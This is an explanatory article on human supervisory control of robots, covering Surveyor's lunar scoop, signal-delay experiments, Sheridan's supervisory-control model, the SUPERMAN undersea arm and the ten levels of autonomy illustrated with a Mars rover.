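# Human supervisory control of autonomous robots: monitoring, intervention and the power to stop the machine, from early space robotics onward

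## Robots at a distance and the people who command them

In supervisory control, a person sets a robot's goals, watches its work and steps in when needed, while a computer handles the movements in between. Engineers developed the idea in the 1960s with mechanical arms on the Moon in mind. A radio signal takes about 2.6 seconds to travel to the Moon and back, and this delay makes steering an arm by hand slow and awkward. Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who helped devise the idea, notes in *Teleoperation, Telepresence, and Telerobotics* that the supervised machine need not be remote. But the difficulties of supervisory control are easiest to see on space missions, where the person in charge often cannot reach the machine in time.

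### Picking up a rock

To lift a small rock off the ground, a robot arm needs sensors, which turn facts about the world into signals. A camera shows where the rock lies, and a gauge in the gripper might measure how hard the fingers squeeze. The arm also needs actuators, which turn signals into force or motion. On arms of roughly human size, these are mostly electric motors.

Feedback is information about the result of one movement that helps to determine the next. For example, a robot arm closes its fingers a little, a gauge measures the grip, and the fingers close further if the grip is weak or stop if it is firm. Engineers call this cycle a control loop. Either a computer inside the arm or a person must compare the reading with the goal and choose the next movement.

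In April 1967 two people at a desk in Pasadena operated a small motorised scoop on the Moon. The scoop was on the end of a folding scissor linkage on Surveyor III, an uncrewed American lander. *Surveyor Surface Sampler Instrument* (Rouze, Clary and colleagues, 1968) describes three motors that swung the scoop sideways, raised and lowered it, and extended and retracted it, and a fourth that worked its door. The builders had less than five months between the go-ahead and delivery, and they left out the force and position sensors included in an earlier design. They hoped to estimate force from the current each motor drew, but a telemetry fault on the spacecraft prevented this. That left the operators with a television camera that could send a picture about every four seconds at best.

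*Digging on the Moon* (Scott, 1967) describes how people on Earth operated a scoop on the Moon. Ronald Scott, a soil engineer at Caltech, sat in front of a monitor with Floyd Roberson of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL). Each command ran one motor for either 2.0 or 0.1 seconds. They looked at the latest picture, worked out how many long or short steps would bring the scoop to the right spot, and wrote the steps down. A colleague checked the list and passed it to a controller, who transmitted it through the Goldstone antenna. Another picture then arrived, and they decided what to do next. This was a complete control loop, with the sensor and motors on the Moon and the decisions made on Earth.

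When the team tried to pick up what looked like a rock, the scoop's door crushed it, and it turned out to be a clod of soil. Nobody on Earth could feel the clod give way, though a force gauge in the door and a simple circuit beside it might have stopped the motor at the first resistance. Five days later the team gripped a real stone. JPL estimated the pressure on it at 100 pounds per square inch or more, and it did not break. The stone disappeared while the scoop was moving to set it on the lander's footpad, and the team noticed only afterwards. Scott thought the door had squirted it out. The designers had put a spring between the motor and the door to keep the door pressing after the motor stopped, and this one automatic part of the grip was apparently what lost the stone.

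During that first lunar day, operators had the scoop switched on for 18 hours and 22 minutes and sent it 5,879 commands, but its four motors ran for just under 30 minutes altogether. Signal delay accounts for only a small part of the difference. Waiting out a full 2.6-second round trip after each of the 1,898 commands the scoop actually executed would have taken about 82 minutes. Most of the time must have gone on pictures, checks and thinking. The method also had a safety property that later machines would not get so easily. Each motor ran for two seconds at most, so it came to rest on its own when operators stopped sending commands. They also had an "all motors off" command.

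### Teleoperators, robots and telerobots

The usual vocabulary comes from Sheridan, and the survey *Space Telerobotics* (Fong, Zumbado and colleagues, 2013) adopts it. A *teleoperator* is a machine that lets a person move about, sense and handle things at a distance. At a minimum, it has artificial sensors, arms and hands, a vehicle to carry them, and communication channels to and from the operator. Sheridan defines a *robot* as "a machine that senses and acts upon its environment autonomously", with behaviour that looks something like human intelligence. A *telerobot* is a teleoperator that "acts as a robot for short periods" while a human supervisor monitors it and reprograms it from time to time.

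To fetch the rock with a plain teleoperator, the person moves a joystick and the distant gripper follows throughout. This continuous, direct control is *teleoperation* in the narrow sense. With a telerobot, the person marks the rock in a picture and orders the arm to fetch it. The arm then reads its own gauge and adjusts its own fingers until it has the rock or gets stuck, while the person watches and decides what it should do next. A fully autonomous robot would also have chosen which rock to fetch.

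The National Research Council's *Telerobotics* (1995) calls the distinction between robots and telerobots "fuzzy and a matter of degree", and uses "telerobot" for any robot that a person controls from afar, however autonomous it is. Other writers apply the labels differently. Sheridan counts Surveyor as an early lunar teleoperator, whereas Fong and colleagues exclude landers from their list of space telerobots and begin it with Lunokhod 1, the Soviet rover that people on Earth drove across the Moon from November 1970. Niemeyer, Preusche and colleagues, in their *Telerobotics*, date the first telerobotic system in space to 1993, when ROTEX, a German arm aboard the Space Shuttle, used its own sensors to help carry out commands from the ground. These two starting dates are 23 years apart largely because the sources differ on how much a machine must do for itself to count as a telerobot.

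For the question of who is in charge, the label matters less than which loops the machine closes alone, and for how long.

### Why keep a person on Earth

Space agencies could in principle avoid this difficulty by sending someone to stand beside the robot, but Sheridan cited hazard and the high cost of life support as obstacles. *Why Moon and Mars* (Glaze, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) projects, from NASA's current planning, that four people who spend about 30 days on the lunar surface will need 5,000 to 6,000 kilograms of supplies a year. That is 42 to 50 kilograms per person per day, all shipped from Earth. A Mars expedition would last two to three years, with perhaps one chance to resupply every two years.

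Even when a crew is on site, its time is scarce. *Telerobotic Operations with Time Delay, Results from the ISECG GAP Assesment Team* (Wedler, Metcalfe and colleagues, 2018) reports the findings of a working group of the world's space agencies. The group concluded from experience on the International Space Station that specialists on the ground might do much inspection and maintenance more effectively through robots.

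The opposite approach is to automate everything and dispense with the person. Sheridan objected that many jobs in space are unpredictable or come up only once, so no one can program a machine for them in advance or justify the weight and cost of a special device. For example, on Surveyor 7, which landed in 1968 with a nearly identical scoop, a sensor head for analysing soil chemistry jammed before it reached the ground. Scott and Roberson, in *Soil mechanics surface sampler*, report that they used the scoop to free it and later to move it onto a rock. The scoop was made for digging, but it could be used this way because people were looking at the pictures and thought of it.

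In 1995 the National Research Council wrote that robots should not do everything because they were "not that capable". That judgment applied to the robots of the time, but space adds a handicap that is slower to go away, because radiation and cold force designers to use slow, hardened electronics. The processors on Curiosity, the rover that NASA landed on Mars in 2012, run at 200 megahertz, while an ordinary phone at the time ran at least five times as fast. Owners are also cautious with a machine they cannot replace. Curiosity's mission cost $2.5 billion, and nobody can drive out to right the rover if it tips over.

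So people remain involved, usually from Earth and sometimes in large numbers. More than 300 people took part in ground operations during the first 90 days of Spirit and Opportunity, the two rovers that reached Mars in 2004.

### How long a signal takes

Radio travels at the speed of light, about 299,800 kilometres per second, and nothing will hurry it. If the robot is at distance *d* and light travels at speed *c*, the shortest possible time between sending a command and seeing its effect is

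*t* = 2*d* / *c*

At the Moon's average distance of 384,400 kilometres, a radio signal takes 2.6 seconds to get there and back (768,800 kilometres divided by 299,800 kilometres per second). NASA's *Mars Fact Sheet* gives the distance from Earth to Mars as 55.7 to 401.3 million kilometres, depending on where the two planets are in their orbits. A signal therefore takes between 3.1 and 22.3 minutes to travel one way, and twice as long for a round trip.

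The space station is much closer, in low Earth orbit some 400 kilometres up, but a ground antenna can reach it only briefly on each pass. For longer contact, operators send signals up to a relay satellite in geosynchronous orbit, about 36,000 kilometres above the Earth, and back down to the spacecraft. A command and its reply travel four such legs, about 144,000 kilometres in all, which takes half a second. JPL's *Time-delayed operation of a telerobot via geosynchronous relay* gives delays from half a second to two seconds, depending on the number of relays.

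| Where the robot is | One-way signal path | Light time, round trip | Round-trip delay in practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low orbit, directly overhead | 400 km | 0.003 s | about 0.02 s on one German experiment |
| Low orbit, through one relay satellite | about 72,000 km | 0.5 s | 0.5 to 2 s; several seconds on some systems |
| Moon | 384,400 km | 2.6 s | up to 14 s expected for Artemis crews |
| Mars at its nearest | 55.7 million km | 6.2 min | light time plus processing |
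| Mars at its farthest | 401.3 million km | 44.6 min | light time plus processing |

The delays in the last column are often much longer than physics requires, because computers and ground stations add their own. ROTEX, in low orbit, had a round-trip delay of six to seven seconds, longer than light takes to reach the Moon and return. Fong and colleagues give about 3 to 10 seconds of delay in commands and telemetry when controllers in Houston operate the space station's arm. Better engineering can remove some of this added delay, but it cannot shorten the 44.6 minutes, which is set by the speed of light. The 0.02 seconds in the table comes from ROKVISS, a small German arm on the outside of the station with a direct radio link to its operators.

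The delay an operator can tolerate depends on the task. In the JPL work, delay begins to compromise the operation of a telerobot at a few hundred milliseconds. Fong and colleagues give stricter limits for an operator who has live high-resolution stereo video and can feel through the controls what the distant hand is touching: a delay of no more than 25 milliseconds and a link of at least 3 megabits per second. According to an article in SpaceNews, a delay of 2.6 seconds gave the Apollo astronauts little trouble in conversation but can badly slow exploration by remote control.

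Besides introducing delay, conventional space links carry between a few hundred bits and a few megabits per second, so the supervisor may get a handful of still pictures where a driver would want continuous video. Links also drop out. About every 26 months, the Sun comes between Earth and Mars and disrupts the radio signal, for two to three weeks by McBrayer, Chai and Judd's estimate in *Communication Delays, Disruptions, and Blackouts for Crewed Mars Missions*. Mission teams ordinarily put their robots in a planned safe mode until the disruption ends.

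### What the machine has to do alone

Suppose a rover is moving at 5 centimetres per second when its camera shows a ledge ahead, and a supervisor on Earth orders a stop as soon as the picture arrives. On the Moon, the rover travels another 13 centimetres between taking the picture and receiving the order. On Mars, it travels 19 metres when the planet is nearest to Earth and 134 metres when it is farthest, and the picture is already out of date when the supervisor sees it. Wedler and colleagues warn that without live data, people may base decisions on obsolete information and endanger the machine.

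Missions use two remedies for the delay. One is to command motion in small steps and wait for the result each time, as Scott and Roberson did. This is tolerable when the wait is seconds, but when Mars is at its farthest, a team that waited for a reply after every step could send at most 32 steps in 24 hours. The other is to move the most urgent control loops into the machine, so that it detects the ledge and stops by itself. Fong and colleagues find that safeguarding (avoiding hazards, detecting collisions, checking limits, managing power) has been the main use of autonomy in space telerobots. Designers gave these robots some independence chiefly so that they would survive while no human could help them.

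How much independence a robot needs depends heavily on where it works. Astronauts steered the Shuttle's arm, which first flew in November 1981, to move cargo in and out of the payload bay. They were a few metres away and could often see it directly. Crews on the space station also steer its larger, 17.6-metre arm by hand. Controllers on the ground have operated that arm too since 2005, but because of the signal delay they may only start automatic sequences and watch them run. For the Mars rovers, from Sojourner in 1997 to Spirit, Opportunity and Curiosity, a team typically sends a day's commands in one batch. The rover carries them out using its own sensors, and the team studies the results before writing the next batch.

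During such a drive, the supervisors have already sent their orders but do not yet know the results. They chose the destination, but they cannot see a wheel slip as it happens, and an order to stop may arrive after the drive is over. They are still responsible for the rover. What must a person be able to see, decide and do to remain in charge of a machine that acts on its own?

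## Supervisory control and the delay problem that led to it

A person who steers a distant robot arm by hand has to watch each movement, judge it and order the next one. In the early 1960s, Sheridan and his doctoral student William Ferrell measured how a signal delay affects this work. They found that people could still do it, although engineers had suspected it would be impossible. The delay slowed people down so consistently that a short formula could predict how long a job would take.

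### Moving and waiting

In the first experiment, people used a simple remote hand to reach a small block and grasp it. The hand could slide in two directions and close its jaws. They could see the hand clearly but not the control they were moving, and the hand followed the control after a delay of 0, 1.0, 2.1 or 3.2 seconds. The longest delay is slightly more than a radio signal takes to travel to the Moon and back. Sheridan and Ferrell (1963), in *Remote Manipulative Control with Transmission Delay*, concluded that under certain circumstances they could predict how long a person would need with a delay from measurements made without one.

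An operator would naturally keep such a hand moving while watching the gap close, but this doesn't work when the picture is delayed. If the operator waits for the picture to show that the hand has arrived before ordering a stop, the hand overshoots, like the rover at the ledge. Correcting the error in the same way causes another overshoot in the opposite direction.

Most operators avoided this problem without instruction by making one movement, holding still until they saw its result, and then making the next. Ferrell (1965), in *Remote manipulation with transmission delay*, called this "move-and-wait" and found it on complex tasks as well as simple ones. Each movement is *open-loop*, meaning that no feedback guides it while it is under way. Surveyor's operators worked in much the same way two years later, one still picture at a time.

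Every wait costs about the same, so the extra time depends mainly on how many waits there are. Let *T*₀ be the time a person takes without delay, *N* the number of separate movements, *r* a reaction time, which the experimenters set at 0.2 seconds, and *w* the round-trip delay. The predicted time is roughly

*T* = *T*₀ + *N* × (*r* + *w*)

A job that needs ten movements and takes ten seconds without delay would take 38 seconds on the Moon, where the signal's round trip is 2.6 seconds. Each movement adds a wait equal to the delay plus 0.2 seconds, so the total is 10 + 10 × 2.8. Every further second of delay adds ten seconds to the job. *Factorial Study of Remote Manipulation with Transmission Time Delay* (Black, 1970) gives a delay of five to six seconds for lunar signals sent through relay satellites. At six seconds, the same job takes 72 seconds.

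The number of movements depends on how precise the job is. Ferrell measured difficulty as the logarithm of the distance the hand must travel divided by the error allowed at the end, and the number of waits rose linearly with this measure. Moving a peg 20 centimetres to a hole with 1 centimetre of clearance is therefore as hard as moving it 40 centimetres to a hole with 2 centimetres of clearance. Each halving of the clearance adds the same number of waits.

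Operators who move and wait work more slowly to stay accurate. *Determining the Threshold of Time-Delay for Teleoperation Accuracy and Efficiency*, a later study related to remote surgery, tested how they performed when they could not slow down. People tracing a path began to move and pause when the delay exceeded 1.5 seconds. When the experimenters forced them to keep up a pace instead, their accuracy at delays above 1.5 seconds fell substantially, and some could not finish within the 90 seconds allowed. The threshold varies with the task, and in other work operators gave up continuous control at a delay of a quarter of a second.

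### A full arm and a late picture

Ferrell's remote hand was rudimentary, so it was unclear whether a realistic arm would behave the same way. James Black, a master's student of Sheridan's, used an arm with six degrees of freedom, or six independent ways to move, enough to bring a hand to any point at any angle. The operator held a control arm, called the master, and the remote arm, called the slave, copied its movements.

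Black delayed the picture by threading one videotape through two recorders. The first recorded the scene and the second played it back 26.25 inches further along the tape, which ran at 7.5 inches per second, so the operator saw everything 3.5 seconds after it happened. Earphones played white noise so that operators could not follow the arm's movements by listening to the motors. Three students practised for four and a half hours each. They then completed 360 runs in all, with and without the delay, in which they stacked blocks, moved a peg from one hole to another and fitted a plate over a peg. All three adopted move-and-wait, though none had heard of the earlier studies, and completion time again rose in proportion to the number of waits.

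With the 3.5-second delay, the jobs took about ten times as long as without it. Black regarded the round number as a coincidence, and a different delay would give a different factor. If people made just as many movements at the Moon's 2.6-second delay, the formula suggests the work would still take about eight times as long.

Most of the difficulty caused by the delay came at the end of each job, when the operator had to line things up. Depth is hard to judge on a flat screen, and without a delay the students solved this by wiggling the hand around the target until it looked right. This required rapid feedback, so it did not work with the delay. The size of the hole in the plate, 1.0 inch or 0.625 inches for a half-inch peg, made little difference to them without the delay but a clear difference with it. Even waiting was difficult, because breathing alone could move the control arm enough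 to spoil an alignment.

The students also had no sense of touch, because Black had switched off the arm's force feedback. Sometimes they pressed the jaws so hard against the table that the mechanical hand could no longer move sideways, and they corrected this only after several rounds of moving and waiting. Turning the feedback on would not have helped. In the chapter that defines the telerobot, Sheridan reports that both theory and experiment show that a delayed force pushing continuously on the operator's hand at the control makes the whole system unstable. The operator feels a collision that happened seconds ago, the push moves the control, and that movement is sent as a new command.

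### The proposal of 1967

An engineer can reduce how often the work stops to wait for a person, even though the delay itself remains. Ferrell and Sheridan (1967), in *Supervisory control of remote manipulation*, proposed doing this with a computer at the remote site that would make limited decisions on its own while a person on Earth supervised it. Their other reason for the proposal was that the operator could not directly observe the place where the arm was working.

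The table shows the formula's results for the ten-second job, first when it is done by hand in ten movements and then when a computer beside the arm carries it out from a single instruction.

| Round-trip delay | By hand, ten movements | One instruction |
|---|---|---|
| 2.6 s (Moon) | 38 s | 13 s |
| 6 s (Moon through relays) | 72 s | 16 s |
| 6.2 min (Mars at its nearest) | 62 min | 6.4 min |
| 44.6 min (Mars at its farthest) | 7.4 h | 45 min |

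The last column is optimistic because it relies on the arm being as quick alone as under a person's direct control, and succeeding the first time. Each failure that needs human help adds another round trip, so an arm that got stuck nine times on this job would take about as long as a person moving and waiting.

Sheridan's laboratory had already begun to try the idea. In *A Computer Simulation Experiment of Supervisory Control of Remote Manipulation*, McCandlish (1966) drew a pair of fingers, a block and ground with two holes on a computer screen. Three friends spent several hundred hours as his subjects. They could steer the fingers with two knobs or switch on one of three short programs, which picked up the block, found the narrow hole, or lowered the block and let go.

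The search program is an example of a limited decision. It lowered the block to the ground and recorded the height, then lifted it, moved it to the right and lowered it again. When the block went below the recorded height, it was over the hole. An operator steering each of these movements on the Moon from Earth would have had to wait after every step. While a program was running, the computer ignored the operator's steering, but the operator could switch the program off at any time.

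The results were less favorable than the calculations. Supervision had some advantages when the task was hard to do by hand, but McCandlish (1967) added in a second edition that the programs reduced the strain of watching more than they shortened the job. People needed more training to use them. They also tended to want a picture while a program ran, to stay confident that it was doing what they had intended, though McCandlish had only anecdotal evidence for this. If this is typical, supervisors still want to see the movements after handing them over to a program.

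### Two computers and three loops

Sheridan later described an arrangement with one computer beside the person and another beside the task. Toshiyuki Inagaki's *監視制御とは* ("What is supervisory control?", 2018) uses Sheridan's names for them. The *human-interactive computer* translates the person's instructions for the machine and turns the reports that come back into displays a person can read. The *task-interactive computer* receives the translated instructions and controls the arm.

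This makes three loops. At the far end, the task-interactive computer reads the sensors and drives the motors many times during a single movement, with no signal delay. At home, the human-interactive computer responds at once when the person asks for readings or tries out a plan. The third loop carries goals out and reports back between the two computers, and it is slow because it is the only one that crosses the distance. Under direct control, every correction would have to cross that distance.

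An instruction such as "remove the nut" is also a much shorter message than the stream of hand movements it replaces, which helps when the link has low bandwidth. If the link fails, the task-interactive computer still has its instructions. In *Superman*, a report on a computer-controlled undersea arm, Brooks and Sheridan (1979) wanted a remote vehicle that lost contact to be able to continue its task, stop, or return to the surface. Someone has to choose among these options in advance, and the right choice depends on how dangerous the object the vehicle is holding is.

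Supervisory control can give the operator less information than direct control, which is slow but shows the operator whatever the camera captures. In Brooks and Sheridan's account, the remote computer sends back only the information necessary for effective supervision, and a designer must decide beforehand what that is. If the designer leaves out the gripper reading, the supervisor may learn that the arm has reached the tray but not that the gripper is empty.

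### Five things a supervisor does

Brooks and Sheridan modelled the person's role on that of a boss, who plans the work, teaches subordinates how to do it, monitors them, corrects them when they fall short, and trusts them to carry on. The five roles in Sheridan's standard list are plan, teach, monitor, intervene and learn. Collecting one rock from the Moon involves all five.

The supervisor begins by planning. A picture from the landing site shows a fist-sized rock lying clear of its neighbours. The supervisor decides that the arm should fetch it, and sets how hard the gripper may squeeze, how many attempts to allow, and what position the arm should hold if they all fail. None of this requires waiting for a signal from the Moon, and the supervisor can use a computer model of the arm to check whether the plan is possible.

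The supervisor teaches the machine by turning the plan into instructions. This can mean marking the rock in the picture and calling up a stored routine: lower the hand until it touches, close the fingers until the gauge reads the chosen force, lift, check that the gauge still registers a load, and carry the rock to the tray. A routine also needs to cover failure. If the gauge registers no load after the lift, the arm should open its fingers and stay where it is.

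Then the arm starts, and the supervisor monitors it by comparing each report with what they expected from the plan. The reports are at least 1.3 seconds old. Halfway to the tray, the force reading drops to zero while the arm keeps moving, so the supervisor can tell that the arm has lost the stone. On Surveyor, nobody noticed the loss of the stone until afterwards.

The supervisor now intervenes, stopping the arm so that it does not finish the trip without the rock. They look for the rock, then either steer the hand by eye, moving it and waiting to see the result, or send a corrected instruction. Once the rock is in the tray, they review the record to learn from it. Perhaps smooth stones slip at this setting, and the stored routine needs a firmer grip or a slower swing.

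*Human Supervisory Control of Automation*, a summary of Sheridan's later account, explains that planning and learning usually take place outside the live monitoring loop. Time pressure is therefore greatest in monitoring and intervening, the roles that distance weakens most. A supervisor working with a 2.6-second delay can still stop a slow arm mid-job. When Mars is at its farthest, the supervisor influences the robot almost entirely through the plan and the instructions.

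Trust is no longer on the list of roles, but it still matters. According to the same account, people hand work over to the computer to the extent that they believe it can do the work, so designers need to make sure this belief is accurate.

About 10,000 industrial robots were in use by 1981. In *Human Factors and Robotics*, Parsons and Kearsley (1981) called the division of labour between robots and people the principal issue in designing a workplace around robots. Designers had to decide which functions, tasks and even parts of tasks to give the machine. Parsons and Kearsley saw little possibility that people would disappear from the work altogether.

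Parsons and Kearsley proposed to settle this by comparing what people and robots could do. They reported that arms and grippers were the most developed parts of the robots of 1981. Sensing was poor, and no available vision system could handle complex recognition fast enough for real work. Programming languages that let an operator state only the desired result were still being researched. On that evidence, a robot could make the movements while a person found the rock and worked out the steps.

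A division of work by ability has to change whenever the abilities do. Better cameras and software would shift the search for the rock from the person to the machine. Sheridan's roles depend less on ability because they describe how a person manages a job, whatever the machine can do. A supervisor whose robot finds its own rocks still has to specify what the rocks are for and notice when the robot collects the wrong ones. But the roles do not specify how much work a designer should hand over to the machine, which was the practical question on the factory floor.

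### SUPERMAN

Undersea work gave engineers a reason to pursue supervisory control on Earth. In 1966 a remotely operated vehicle called CURV helped recover a hydrogen bomb from the seabed off Palomares in Spain, and within about a decade more than 50 remote vehicles were working under water, most of them connected by cable. A vehicle without a cable would have to communicate by sound, which travels through water at about 1,600 metres per second. At a depth of two kilometres, it would have the same round-trip delay as a robot on the Moon.

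Thurston Brooks and Sheridan built a system called SUPERMAN, short for "supervisory manipulation", with money from the Office of Naval Research and MIT's Sea Grant programme. The system used the same type of arm as Black's experiments, connected to a computer that could measure the forces on the arm. An operator could teach the system a job by moving the arm and pressing labelled buttons. In the routine for removing a nut, the hand grasps the nut, turns it, and pulls back gently. If it meets resistance, the nut is still on its thread, and the hand returns and turns again. If not, the hand drops the nut in a box.

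A routine like this is of little use if the nut has to be where it was during the lesson. Brooks and Sheridan distinguished absolute tasks, such as taking a tool from a rack bolted to the vehicle, from relative tasks, where the object may be anywhere. For a relative task, the operator places the hand on the new nut and presses a button, and the computer shifts the whole routine to match. In mathematical terms, a matrix *A* describes where the hand was and which way it pointed at the start of the lesson, and a matrix *B* describes the same for the new job. Each recorded hand position *P* then becomes

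*P*′ = *B* *A*⁻¹ *P*

The inverse matrix *A*⁻¹ expresses the old position relative to the old starting point, and *B* places it relative to the new one. The person handles the recognition, which was the hard part for computers of the time, and leaves the turning and pulling to the machine.

The operator could interrupt a routine by pulling on the control arm or by pressing a stop button, which froze all action until the operator chose to continue or take over. By then the remote arm had usually moved away from the control arm's position, so the system had to realign the two before the operator could take over.

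In *Experimental Evaluation of the Concept of Supervisory Manipulation*, Brooks and Sheridan tested whether supervisory control was worthwhile by comparing it with four kinds of manual control on six tasks: fetching a tool, returning it, removing a nut, sorting 13 samples into two buckets by size, opening or closing a valve, and digging with a shovel. Operators watched through one or two television cameras, with no delay. A full set of trials would have taken 1,120 runs, but some of the computer's times never varied, and omitting the repeats reduced the number to 680.

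Brooks, with more than 200 hours of practice, served as the experienced operator. Four others had trained until they stopped improving, about 20 hours on average, and could win drinks for the best combination of speed and accuracy. Two had only three hours' practice. The time for a supervised job was the time the person took to get the hand into position plus the time the computer took to do the rest. For the tool rack, the person only pressed a button. For digging, the person still decided where to put the shovel, and the computer scooped and emptied it.

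| Manual control | How the person moved the arm | Did supervision save time? |
|---|---|---|
| Switches | each switch drove one of the arm's motions | yes, on every kind of job |
| Joystick | pushing the stick further moved the arm faster | yes, on every kind of job |
| Control arm without force feedback | the remote arm copied the control arm | on jobs that call for a sense of force |
| Control arm with force feedback | the same, and the operator felt resistance | rarely; working by hand was slightly faster |

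Even without a delay, supervisory control was faster than most manual methods, and it produced fewer errors than any of them, including the fast control arm with force feedback. Errors included collisions, dropped tools and lost samples. The gains were largest on jobs that took only a button press, and novices gained more than trained operators. Brooks and Sheridan saw no reason in principle why the computer should be slower than a skilled operator, since it could copy the best human path. In practice, it spent time on calculation and followed rigid paths, while people blended one movement into the next.

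Two effects appeared that the experiment was not designed to measure. Operators working by hand complained of fatigue and boredom and rested between runs, while those supervising the arm did one run after another without asking for a break. The supervising operators also made a new kind of mistake in the sorting job, where they occasionally pressed the wrong button and the arm carried a sample to the wrong bucket as instructed.

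The evidence is limited because only one person did the valve and digging jobs, and the most practised operator had built the system. Brooks and Sheridan expected supervisory control to have a greater advantage under delay, which seems very likely given the earlier experiments, but they had not yet tested this. Work for NASA found supervisory control better both with a simulated three-second delay and without it. Another early trial, *Supervisory control of remote manipulation: A preliminary evaluation*, also found that operators were faster under supervisory control than under manual control, and that they preferred it.

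### Sharing, predicting and automating

SUPERMAN used *traded* control, in which the computer controlled the whole arm until the routine ended or the person took it back. In *shared* control, the person and computer work on the same task at the same time. For example, the person guides a robot hand across a window while the computer presses the sponge against the glass with a steady force. Sheridan's group allowed a supervisor to use either method, but the two are very different under delay, because the person guiding the sponge is still inside a control loop that crosses the distance and has to move and wait.

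A *predictive display* reduces the waiting but leaves all the steering to the operator. A computer at the operator's end holds a model of the remote arm. When the operator moves the control, a stick figure of the arm moves immediately on top of the delayed television picture, showing where the real arm should be when the signal catches up. The operator can confidently make several movements before stopping to check, rather than waiting after each one. Sheridan distinguishes this from a planning simulator, where the operator rehearses on the model and sends nothing to the real machine until satisfied.

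A stick figure drawn from a model can predict an arm's movement through empty space quite well, but a hand that meets a stuck bolt may behave in ways the model does not include. Sheridan (1993), in *Space teleoperation through time delay*, therefore recommends prediction only for free movement. On contact, the remote computer should control how stiffly the arm responds to a push, much as a person relaxes the wrist when fitting a key into a lock. This is a minimal form of supervisory control, since the machine closes one loop and the person directs everything else.

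Full automation would remove the person even from that role. Brooks and Sheridan quote Sheridan's reason for keeping people, which is that "we automate what we understand and can predict" and hope the supervisor will deal with the rest. A 1983 workshop of nine specialists distinguished supervisory control from full automation in terms of goals. According to Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, a supervisory system can never be completely closed, because the human supervisor must be able to set subgoals. On this view, a machine that works alone for an hour is still under supervision if a person can then give it a new goal. The workshop also warned that such systems remain vulnerable to errors in the supervisor's own decisions, as the sorting job had shown on a small scale.

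### A problem that space programmes went around

Thirty years after the first delay experiments, Sheridan wrote with some frustration that space programmes had mostly avoided the delay and had not attempted to operate manipulators from the ground. He suggested that the United States might have got further, at lower cost, if it had committed to working despite the delay.

The complaint cannot be tested, but the funding history fits it. By Sheridan's account, space teleoperation had little support through the 1970s, after NASA cancelled the nuclear rocket project that had sponsored much of the earlier work. However, a damaged submersible can return to its ship for repair and a spacecraft usually cannot, so laboratory results with blocks and nuts were weak grounds for risking a spacecraft.

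By 1993 Sheridan was recommending higher-level supervisory control for any task that was predictable enough, and he expected more tasks to qualify as sensors and models improved. A supervisor might hand over the whole job when it involved a familiar tool in a familiar rack, but with an unknown rock might be wiser to let the robot control only the closing of its fingers.

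## Levels of autonomy between manual control and full independence

There are many arrangements between steering a robot arm by hand and handing over a whole job, but engineers in the 1970s had no common way to describe them. According to the textbook *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, people then tended to think of a system as either automated or not. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) instead proposed a scale of ten steps. Sheridan and Verplank were working on underwater robots and wanted some of the benefits of autonomy before anyone knew how to build a fully autonomous machine.

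Each step on such a scale is a *level of autonomy*, which describes how a person and a machine divide decisions and actions between them. Sheridan and Verplank used the term "levels of automation", and many later authors use the two terms interchangeably.

### Ten ways to divide a decision

The original table ran to three pages, and most later works copy a condensed list from 2000. The table below paraphrases that list and adds what each level leaves to the supervisor.

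| Level | What the computer does | What the supervisor can do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | Decide and act alone |
| 2 | Lists all the options | Choose one and carry it out |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Choose one and carry it out |
| 4 | Suggests a single option | Follow the suggestion or ignore it |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the supervisor agrees | Approve or refuse before the action |
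| 6 | Announces an action, waits a limited time, then acts | Veto the action within that time |
| 7 | Acts, then always reports | Learn of the action afterwards |
| 8 | Acts, and reports only if asked | Find out by asking |
| 9 | Acts, and reports only if it decides to | Learn what the computer chooses to report |
| 10 | Decides and acts, ignoring the supervisor | Nothing |

The supervisor's power shrinks unevenly down the table. Up to level 4, nothing happens until the supervisor acts. At level 5 the computer carries out the action, but only if the supervisor approves. At level 6 it goes ahead unless the supervisor objects, so a supervisor who is asleep, distracted or out of contact has in effect agreed. At level 7 the supervisor has no say over the action and is only told about it, and at levels 8 and 9 even being told is less certain.

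Engineers often describe the change between levels 5 and 6 with the terms *human in the loop* and *human on the loop*. *Perspectives on Level of Autonomy Decisions in Space Robotics* (Smith, Mott and Williams, 2024) uses the first term for a robot that needs a person's command before it acts, and the second for a robot that acts by itself while a person oversees it and can veto an action.

Inagaki and his colleagues found in 1998 that the scale lacked an important step between levels 6 and 7, and they added it as level 6.5. At this level, the computer announces what it is about to do and then does it, without giving the supervisor a chance to veto the action. The warning spares the supervisor a surprise, which may matter when the machine has to move too quickly for anyone to object.

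The condensed list also lost some of the original's meaning. *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2011) notes that at level 6 of the 1978 table, the computer informs the person "in plenty of time to stop it". The condensed list instead gives the person "a restricted time to veto", which a designer could satisfy with a half-second warning.

### A rover at the foot of a slope

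Suppose a rover on Mars reaches a slope of loose soil, and its supervisor wants to study a crater on the other side. Going around the slope would take a day, while crossing it would take a few minutes but the rover might get stuck halfway.

At level 4, the rover's computer recommends crossing. The supervisor studies the pictures and then sends commands for whichever route they prefer. At level 5, the supervisor only has to approve, and the rover works out the wheel movements itself. It stays at the foot of the slope until the approval arrives. When Mars is at its farthest, each approval delays the rover by at least 44.6 minutes, so ten such decisions in a day would mean more than seven hours of waiting.

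At level 6, the rover reports that it will start crossing at a stated time unless the supervisor vetoes the move. A supervisor who doubts the soil is safe can stop the crossing only if the report and the veto both arrive in time, so the rover will cross if the link fails.

At level 7, the supervisor first learns of the decision from a report that the rover has crossed or is stuck. At level 8, the supervisor gets a report only by asking for one. At level 9, a program determines whether to report the crossing. If it is designed to report only failures, it will not report a crossing in which the wheels slipped badly but the rover got through, and the supervisor may then send the rover home by the same route. At level 10, the rover crosses if its computer selects crossing, even if the supervisor orders it to go around.

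This sequence doesn't include stopping the rover partway, which a supervisor might well want to do. The crossing takes a few minutes, and on the Moon, where the delay is only seconds, a supervisor could see the wheels sinking and order the rover to stop. Sheridan and Verplank broke the work into functions such as getting options, selecting an action, approving it, starting it and telling the person about it. Johnson and colleagues point out that stopping is missing from the list, although the wording of level 6 implies it. A level 7 rover that obeys a stop command therefore gets the same number as one that has no such command, even though the supervisor can halt only the first during a crossing.

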